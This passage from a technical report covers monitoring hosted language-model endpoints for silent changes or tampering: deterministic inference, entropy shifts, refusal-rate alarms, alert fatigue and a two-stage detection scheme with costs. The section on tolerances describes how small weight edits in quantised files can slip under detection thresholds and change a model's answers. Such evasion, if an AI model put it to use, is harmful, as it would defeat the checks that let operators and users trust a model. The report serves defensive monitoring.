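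An operator can remove this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. With such software, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34 per cent for its own version. Using it only for the probes would reduce the slowdown, but could miss a fault in the ordinary software that serves users.

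Fine-tuning that improves a model can also change its entropy. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares three models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. It measures the branching factor, roughly the effective number of choices the model has at each token. On mathematics, the branching factor fell from 5.31 to 1.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 1.23 to 1.16 for Qwen3-8B. Whether entropy rises or falls can also depend on the measure used. When Gemma 3 12B wrote stories, its branching factor fell by 75 per cent, but the total entropy of a reply rose by 29 per cent because the replies were longer.

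Better accuracy can itself force entropy down, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. On a question with four options, answer entropy can reach 1.33 nats if a model is right 40 per cent of the time, but only 0.43 nats if it is right 90 per cent of the time. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) uses a similar limit to study models as they learn to play games. In most cases variety fell much faster than accuracy rose, and by more than the gain in accuracy required.

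That extra loss of variety may not matter to someone who wants a single correct answer, but it will matter to someone who asks for 20 different ideas. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can raise the reward while the model loses variety and copes less well with new tasks. Scores for individual replies don't show the loss.

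**Changed traffic.** A rise in dangerous requests can increase the refusal rate of an unaltered model, and collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. In the earlier example, the rate rose from 2.8 to 4.6 per cent when the share of dangerous requests doubled. With 10,000 requests in each period, that difference is nearly seven standard errors, which would exceed any sensible alarm threshold. The operator can avoid this by comparing refusal rates within each category of request, if the categories are reliable.

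**Intended safety updates.** Chauvin and colleagues list safety updates among the reasons providers change their models. Such an update may deliberately change the refusal rate, as probably happened with GPT-4 in 2023. An operator who knows about the update needs to record a new baseline. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, replacing one model with a smaller one raised the miss rate to 16.4 per cent when the system kept the old model's settings. Recalibrating on fresh data kept it at 9.9 per cent, within the target of 10.

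A new baseline also makes any tampering that arrived with the update look normal, so the operator should compare the new version with the old one in a full evaluation before replacing the baseline. Customers often can't do this because the old version may no longer be available.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many useless alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Good measurements of this among people who run language models are hard to find, but the workload is easy to estimate. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, hourly tests of 189 endpoints, the number in the logprob survey, would give about 1,660 false alarms a year, or 4.5 a day, compared with only about 160 real changes a year. Investigating the false alarms would take more than 800 hours a year at half an hour each.

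When staff ignore alarms, they miss changes that the test detected. If a test detects 99 per cent of changes but staff investigate only half of its alarms, they will find about half of the changes. They could easily find more with a less sensitive test that raised fewer false alarms, if they then investigated more of its alarms.

### What a tolerance lets through

Ignoring any change below a certain size reduces false alarms from harmless variation, but it can also miss tampering that stays below the same limit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this for quantised model files, which volunteers often produce from a developer's original weights. They compared weights, not outputs, but their results apply to any check with a tolerance.

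Two people who quantise the same model honestly can get slightly different files, because their compilers round some calculations differently. Liu and Tsai counted the weights that differed by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights in the same part of the model. These made up 0.018 per cent of weights between two builds on the same type of processor, and up to 0.19 per cent between builds on different types.

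A checker who doesn't know how the file was built has to tolerate the larger figure. In a model with 1.1 billion weights of the relevant type, an attacker could change about two million at random without detection. A checker who knows which two builds to compare can set a lower limit, which reduces the number of undetected changes to about 200,000.

Attackers need far fewer. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers that represent a single word, keeping each change too small to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same attack failed on a third prompt, so small changes aren't always enough, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

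Removing variation between untampered builds works better than tolerating it. Liu and Tsai compared builds on two types of processor. One compiler setting made the builds identical, and any difference in perplexity was too small to distinguish from noise. A checker can then reject a file that differs by a single bit.

The same trade-off applies to outputs. Richter and colleagues built a tolerance into their test and ran the test on five versions of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. When the tolerance was only as large as the effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five every time. Detection rates fell as they raised the tolerance. Fixed settings and repeatable software are therefore worth some expense to an operator, because they allow a lower tolerance without more false alarms.

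### A two-stage scheme

A cheap, frequent test and an expensive, accurate one can make up for each other's weaknesses. Richter and colleagues, for example, recommend using their test as a screen before a full evaluation. Here is how this might work for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

1. Every hour, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the baseline. This costs about $2.20 a year. Set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and assume that the test detects 90 per cent of real changes.
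2. After an alarm, ask 1,000 benchmark questions ten times each and compare the scores with saved scores on the same questions. This costs about $3.70 if the questions are as short as the algebra questions in the logprob study. For a model with 70 per cent accuracy, the difference has a standard error of about 0.46 points. Report damage if accuracy has fallen by more than 1.4 points, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and detects a two-point fall about 90 per cent of the time.

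Suppose that a quarter of the 0.86 changes a year lower accuracy by two points and the others leave it the same. The expected numbers for one year are:

| What happened | Number a year | Alarms at the first stage | Reports of damage at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8,760 tests | 8.8 | 0.009 |
| Harmless change | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.0006 |
| Harmful change | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Only 2 per cent of first-stage alarms come from harmful changes, compared with 95 per cent of final reports. The scheme costs about $38 a year. Running the full evaluation every hour would cost $32,000 a year. Running it once a month would cost $44 a year, but it would detect a sudden change two weeks late on average.

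The second stage can find only the kinds of damage it tests for. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may score as well as before on mathematics, so the evaluation should include some of those requests. It should also use new answers collected at a different time of day. If a busy server caused the first alarm, testing again while it is still busy could cause another false alarm.

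On the first check, one or other of the two stages misses about a fifth of harmful changes. Comparing each hour with a fixed baseline lets the first stage test for the same change again an hour later, while comparing each day with the day before leaves only a short time to detect it. A fixed baseline also reveals slow drift, but a harmless change will keep setting off the alarm until someone records a second baseline.

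The share of changes that are harmful is a guess, because providers rarely confirm or explain what they changed. If only one change in 100 were harmful, more than half of the final reports would be false, but each endpoint would produce fewer than two reports in a century.
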